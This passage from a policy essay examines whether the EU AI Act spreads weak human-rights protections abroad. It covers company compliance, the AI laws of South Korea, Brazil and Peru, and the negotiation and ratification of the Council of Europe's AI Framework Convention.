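Almada and Radu's argument seems inconsistent. In Bradford's theory, only the strictest rule spreads. If the Act protects rights poorly, a country that protects them directly has a stricter rule on that point. Meeting the EU's requirements would not be enough there, so the Act should not spread.

Almada and Radu raise this problem themselves and answer that a law can be strict about some things and lax about others. It can require more testing and documentation than any other law while leaving open whether a particular use of AI is acceptable. Siegmann and Anderljung's account likewise requires EU rules to be stricter only "on some dimensions". AI regulation is also so technical that companies may struggle to tell in advance where a foreign rule is stricter, and may treat the EU's rules as a safe default.

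Almada and Radu therefore conclude that scholars should distinguish the spread of a legal instrument from the spread of its goals. An American company that adopts European risk files and logs has imported the instrument, but its customers' rights may be no safer. Counting citations of the Act cannot show whether they are.

A law that is weak on rights could still spread in this way, but the harm would be limited. Companies that meet European standards must still obey local laws that protect rights directly, although meeting those standards might make courts or regulators less alert. The side-effect therefore mainly threatens countries where laws on rights are missing or poorly enforced, and people there have less legal protection to lose.

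### What protection is there to lose?

Almada and Radu write of "a reduced level of protection", but whether protection is reduced depends on what it is compared with. If a company did nothing about rights before, following the Act can hardly make it do less. Engler makes this point about AI in regulated products, where the Act sets "a new and higher floor" by requiring manufacturers to assess the AI itself as well as the product around it.

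The Act could benefit people abroad even if companies change nothing there. It requires providers to register many high-risk systems in a public EU database. Brookings' *The limited global impact of the EU AI Act* gives the example of Uber, which would have to register the algorithms that manage its drivers. A driver in São Paulo could then learn something about a system that Uber might never have described in Brazil.

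Applying the Act outside the EU would weaken protection if companies dropped stronger checks they already made. For example, a hiring-software vendor might compare results across all its customers because it fears a scandal. If it stopped once it could advertise compliance with EU law, applicants whom every employer rejects would lose the only check that might have identified them. But a vendor that had never tested its tool for bias would start testing if it adopted the Act's requirements, and applicants would gain something even if the tests missed this pattern across employers.

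The disclosure data suggest that vendors like the first are far more common. In the Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO sample, 72% of companies report no impact assessment of their AI, and only the 208 or so that assess human rights clearly have such a practice to give up. Some companies surely do more than they disclose, and others may overstate what they do. Still, the sample favours large companies, which tend to have more developed AI governance, so the share of all companies that assess human rights is probably lower.

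These numbers do not bear on a weaker version of the claim. Customers, investors or staff might have pushed a company that does nothing now to develop a better practice within a few years, and a European certificate could relieve that pressure. This is plausible, but it would mean that protection rises by less than it otherwise would have, not that it falls.

Researchers could test the stronger claim by tracking companies outside the EU that already assess human rights, and comparing those that adopt the Act's high-risk requirements with similar companies that do not. If the adopters dropped their human rights assessments more often, Almada and Radu would have the evidence they now lack. But the comparison will mean little until the first high-risk rules apply in December 2027.

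## Do other countries and the Council of Europe copy the Act's gaps?

Almada and Radu worry less about other governments than about companies because most governments, unlike the EU, can write rights directly into an AI law. But most proposals for regulating AI require technical knowledge and resources, and many governments are short of both. Some may settle for simpler rules they can manage, while others may leave the difficult choices to the EU and end up "replicating the advantages and shortcomings of the AI Act".

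Governments may also copy for reasons unrelated to expertise. ITIF's *How the Brussels Effect Hinders Innovation in the Global South* (2026) disputes EU leaders' claim that their digital rules spread because other countries share European values. The American think tank argues that countries often copy the rules because of the EU's power. A government that copies under pressure has little reason to look for gaps in the text.

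### Few close copies

Anda Bologa, writing for CEPA, a Washington think tank, found that the Act has inspired few other governments. Apart from Peru, Bologa found similar laws in preparation only in Canada and Brazil. Canada's bill lapsed when the parliamentary session ended in January 2025. The UK, Japan, Singapore, Australia and New Zealand prefer lighter rules.

One explanation, which Bologa cites from Ugo Pagallo of the University of Turin, is that regulators abroad struggle to make sense of the Act because it combines product-safety audits, fundamental-rights tests and voluntary codes in a single statute. Pagallo calls this a "patchwork effect". Bologa also blames the cost of compliance and says that start-ups must pay auditors before they launch anything. That is an exaggeration, since most providers of Annex III systems will assess themselves.

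Pagallo's explanation poses a problem for Almada and Radu's argument. A government without the expertise to write its own AI law may also lack the expertise to adapt the EU's, or to run the authorities that the Act relies on, as Almada later pointed out. But Bologa thinks that a scandal, such as a death caused by a self-driving car, could lead politicians to use the Act as a template. A parliament legislating in a hurry would be especially likely to miss the Act's gaps.

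### South Korea, Brazil and Peru

| Law or bill | Status | What resembles the EU Act | Rights, remedies and assessments |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea: AI Basic Act | In force since January 2026 | A class of "high-impact" uses; transparency duties | A qualified promise of explanations; companies must try to assess effects on fundamental rights |
| Brazil: Bill 2338/2023 | Passed by the Senate in December 2024; no date for a vote in the lower house as of August 2026 | Risk classes, including banned uses | Rights to an explanation, a challenge and human review; compulsory impact assessments for high-risk systems |
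| Peru: Law 31814 and its 2025 regulation | In force, with duties starting in stages | Banned and high-risk uses | Transparency and human oversight for high-risk uses; doubtful enforcement |

South Korea's law borrowed the EU's terms but left out much of its product-safety system. Bologa explains that developers of high-impact systems need no outside audit, and that authorities enforce the law mostly after a system goes on sale. The law bans no uses outright. Fines are capped at 30 million won (about €21,000), whereas the EU can fine a company up to 7% of its worldwide turnover.

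The Korean law's provision on assessing effects on fundamental rights is broader than the EU's but softer. Article 35 directs companies that offer products or services using high-impact AI to "endeavour" to assess these effects in advance. Article 27 of the EU Act requires such an assessment but exempts most private deployers. The Korean law encourages companies to comply by directing public bodies to favour products that have been assessed. It also provides that people affected by AI should be able to get a meaningful explanation, as far as this is technically and reasonably possible.

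South Korea doesn't fit the side-effect argument well, because it has plenty of technical expertise and its law is weak mainly where it departs from the EU's. The Basic Act is also only part of the protection. *Global AI Governance Overview* (Kyrychenko, Mudryi and Chaklosh, 2026) analyses it together with Korea's laws on personal data, networks and product liability. The personal data law already lets people ask for an explanation of fully automated decisions.

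Brazil is the better test, because its bill began with stronger rights than the EU Act and has since changed. Almada and Radu described the 2023 version as mostly rights-based. It gave everyone affected by an AI system of any risk level a set of rights, including rights to information, an explanation and human involvement. People could enforce these rights in court individually or as a group. A group claim could help the 200 applicants in the earlier hiring example, since it might reveal a pattern that no single applicant can see.

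A Senate committee approved a new text on 5 December 2024, and the full Senate passed the bill five days later. *The Artificial Intelligence Legislation in Brazil* (Zanatta and Rielli, 2024) analysed the text between the two votes. The bill kept the rights to information, privacy and non-discrimination for everyone, but only people affected by high-risk systems can demand an explanation, challenge a decision or ask for human review. The senators also removed social media recommender systems from the high-risk list, but kept the impact assessment for high-risk systems. Demarest's *Artificial intelligence reignites debates in the Brazilian House of Representatives* (2026) now describes the bill as part of a trend towards risk-based regulation, and it is fair to call it a mixture of the rights-based and risk-based approaches.

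The narrowing gives Almada and Radu some support. As Brazil's bill limited its strongest rights to fewer people, it came to resemble the EU Act more closely, and it now separates high-risk systems from the rest, as the Act does. But the resemblance does not prove that the EU's example caused the change, and Bologa attributes the weakening of some high-risk provisions to pressure from industry. Even the narrower bill gives individuals more than the EU Act does, because Article 86 provides a right to an explanation but not to human review.

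Brazilians cannot use any of these rights yet. TozziniFreire's *Without A Legal Framework, ANPD And Sectoral Regulators Advance AI Regulation* (2026) reports that the Chamber of Deputies did not hold the vote planned for 27 May 2026 and had set no new date by 21 August. The chamber must also consider a separate government bill, because only the executive may propose new administrative bodies. According to Barbieri Advogados' *Brazil’s AI Act*, the main bill goes back to the Senate if the deputies change it significantly.

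Peru comes closest to the kind of government Almada and Radu have in mind. Its first AI law dates from July 2023, a year before the EU adopted its own, so the EU's influence must have come from the Commission's proposal and the debate around it. The detailed rules followed in September 2025 and, like the EU Act, ban some uses and list others as high-risk. Bologa reports analysts' warnings that Peru lacks the oversight to keep its promises. Peru seems to have copied rules it may not be able to enforce, but it had no general AI law to give up, and nobody has shown that its parliament would otherwise have passed a better one.

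### The Council of Europe's treaty

The Council of Europe is separate from the EU and has 46 member states, including all 27 EU countries. It is best known for the European Convention on Human Rights. It has no single market to build, so its Framework Convention on AI could protect rights without the constraints that shaped the Act, and could have covered some of what the Act leaves out.

Almada and Radu feared that the EU would prevent this. In November 2022 the EU's member states authorised the Commission to negotiate for them. The stated purpose, in the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (EU) 2022/2349* (2022), was to protect the integrity of EU law and keep it consistent with international law. The detailed instructions are in a separate addendum, but Almada and Radu relied on the European Commission's draft, the *Annex to the Recommendation for a Council Decision* (2022).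 By their account, under the draft, negotiators were to seek a risk-based treaty that was fully compatible with the AI Act and gave technical standards and certification an important role.

Their article appeared between the second and third readings of the treaty. They compared the Act with the Council of Europe's *Draft Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2023) and found the draft quite different. Its principles applied to every AI system within its scope, and the level of risk affected only how states should apply them. The Act uses risk to decide which rules apply in the first place. The Council of Europe adopted the final text on 17 May 2024:

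| Subject | Draft of December 2023 | Text adopted in May 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| General principles | Eight, including the preservation of health and possibly the environment | Seven, without health and the environment |
| Remedies | Records of how a system is used and enough information to contest its decisions; a right to complain still under negotiation | All three, with the duty to keep records limited to systems that may significantly affect human rights |
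| Private companies | Three options, each covering companies to some extent | Full duties for public authorities and companies acting for them; states choose how to deal with other companies |
| Risk assessment | Considers the severity, duration and reversibility of harm; states must create mechanisms for bans | Considers severity and probability; states must assess whether bans are needed |
| National security | Several options, all tied to international law | Exempt, on the "understanding" that states respect international law |

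The draft marked its many disputed words with square brackets, so some of the changes are choices between existing options. Others are clear losses, such as the weaker duty on bans. The national security exemption also became looser. One option in the draft exempted national security activities only "if" they complied with international law, and the final text replaced that condition with an understanding that they do.

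The EU did not remake the Council of Europe treaty to match the Act. The final text contains no fixed risk classes, technical standards or checks before a system goes on sale, and it largely keeps the principles and remedies that Almada and Radu saw as the draft's main advantage over the Act.

The Loop's *What the Council of Europe’s new treaty tells us* describes the treaty's attention to risk as a sign of the EU's influence, but the history of the drafts makes this hard to establish. According to *Towards the Final Adoption of the Framework Convention on AI*, the committee that did the preparatory work for the treaty had already suggested classes of low, high and unacceptable risk. The first draft, written before the EU had a mandate to negotiate, had special rules for "unacceptable" and "significant" risks. The Commission's 2021 proposal for the Act may have influenced that early work.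 But those classes disappeared while the EU was taking part in the negotiations, so in this respect the treaty moved away from the Act.

The wording on risk assessment moved towards the Act, which also defines risk by probability and severity. Dropping reversibility from the wording matters for rights, because a wrongful deportation is harder to undo than a wrongful fine. Still, the December draft already mentioned severity and probability in its first article, and the combination is standard in risk management.

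The Council of Europe has a separate method, HUDERIA, for assessing risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Almada and Radu contrasted its broad approach with product-safety checks. A user of the method examines the context in which a system will operate, consults the people it may affect, assesses the possible harms, including how reversible they are, and plans how to prevent or repair them.

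HUDERIA has less legal force than negotiators first planned. In 2022 they were developing it as an appendix to the treaty. Digital Watch's *Convention on AI and human rights (CoE process)* shows that the committee was still working on the method after the treaty was adopted, and the committee published it in November 2024 as guidance that no state has to follow. The treaty still requires governments to ensure that someone assesses risks to rights, but they may choose a less thorough method.

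### Who weakened the treaty?

*Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (Hoxtell, 2025), based partly on interviews, gives the best account of the negotiations. The European Commission and the United States dominated the talks and clashed most over private companies.

The United States wanted binding rules only for governments and companies working on their behalf. Congress had not passed a general AI law, and the Biden administration's executive order applied mostly to federal agencies. Akin's *International Treaty on AI Hits Roadblock on Coverage of Private Companies* reports that the United States, Canada, Israel, Japan and the UK threatened not to sign a treaty that applied to private companies. The Commission wanted to cover companies by default and let states exempt them. Hoxtell notes that this default would have forced the United States to openly exempt its companies from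 a human rights treaty.

The Council of Europe's final text largely gave the Americans what they wanted. Every state must address the risks that private companies create, but it may choose between applying the treaty's own rules and taking other measures. The Commission secured a requirement that states declare their choice, though. PACE, the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly, had always wanted the treaty to cover private companies. Angela Müller of the campaign group AlgorithmWatch warned of "a blank check for Big Tech" during the talks.

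The EU wanted the treaty to cover companies by default, which would have given more protection than the treaty provides, partly because its own Act already covered them. The Global Governance Institute's *The Council of Europe’s draft AI Treaty* also reports that the Commission insisted on including companies while wanting the treaty to align with the Act. Almada and Radu expected alignment with the Act to weaken the treaty, but on this issue it would have strengthened the treaty.

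The positions were reversed on national security. Hoxtell found that American officials wanted the treaty to cover it, partly so that governments with poor human rights records could not join without accepting limits on their security services. The EU's member states refused to give the Commission a mandate on the subject. They had just insisted on excluding national security from the AI Act, and that outcome also settled the Commission's position in Strasbourg. Other states also favoured the exemption, so the EU was not solely responsible for it.

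A gap in the Act therefore reached the Council of Europe's treaty, but the gap did not come from product-safety law. The EU treaties leave national security to the member states, and governments would probably have protected that power whatever form the Act had taken.

The Act also affected the treaty less directly, by making it easier for the EU to compromise. According to Hoxtell, EU officials knew that complying with the Act would satisfy their obligations under the treaty, and that a weak treaty would not lower protection at home. They could therefore give up detail in return for more signatures. Germany, France, Spain and several other member states openly preferred a widely accepted treaty to an ambitious one. Without a law of its own, the EU might have pushed harder for a strong treaty, or it might have had less to offer and achieved even less. This is the most plausible way the Act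 weakened the treaty, and it does not depend on anyone copying the Act's text.

Campaigners had little chance to oppose this because governments kept them out of the drafting group. Campaigners did, however, help to win the duty to assess impacts on human rights. Companies attended fewer meetings once they saw that the treaty would create no direct duties for them.

### What the treaty does now

The treaty is not yet in force. It needs five ratifications, including at least three from Council of Europe member states. The Council of Europe (2026) counted 21 signatories in June 2026, including the United States, the UK, Canada and Japan. In late October, the Dutch government's treaty database (Overheid.nl, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*) still showed only one ratification, by the EU on 15 May.

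The EU's approach makes the remaining ratifications harder to get. The Council of the European Union's *Council Decision on the conclusion, on behalf of the European Union* (2025) provides that only the EU, not its member states, should join. The three ratifications must therefore come from the other 19 members of the Council of Europe, 15 of which have signed.

Under the same decision, the EU will carry out the treaty "exclusively through" the AI Act and other relevant EU law. In its formal declaration, the EU promised to apply the treaty's principles to private companies by implementing the Act. Norway has also promised to apply the principles to companies, while Ukraine chose to take other measures.

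The EU's declaration comes closest to what Almada and Radu feared, since the EU now treats a law built on product safety as its main means of honouring a human rights treaty. The treaty's principles cover any AI system that could interfere with human rights, but most of the Act's duties apply only to high-risk systems, and the EU postponed those duties shortly after ratifying the treaty. The decision lists other laws that help fill the gap, including those on data protection and discrimination. Even so, the treaty will probably add little to the rights people in the EU already have.

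The treaty's effect elsewhere will depend partly on the Conference of the Parties, where the governments that join it will discuss how to interpret it and whether to amend it. The EU wants 27 votes there, one for each member state. It could use them to argue that following the Act is enough to comply with the treaty, and other governments might then find it convenient to do the same.

Countries outside the EU can regulate AI without copying the Act. Norway is incorporating it into its own law, but Bologa reports that Switzerland has decided against copying it. The Swiss government plans to carry out the Council of Europe's AI treaty through targeted changes to existing laws, while keeping them compatible enough with EU rules to spare Swiss companies unnecessary costs.
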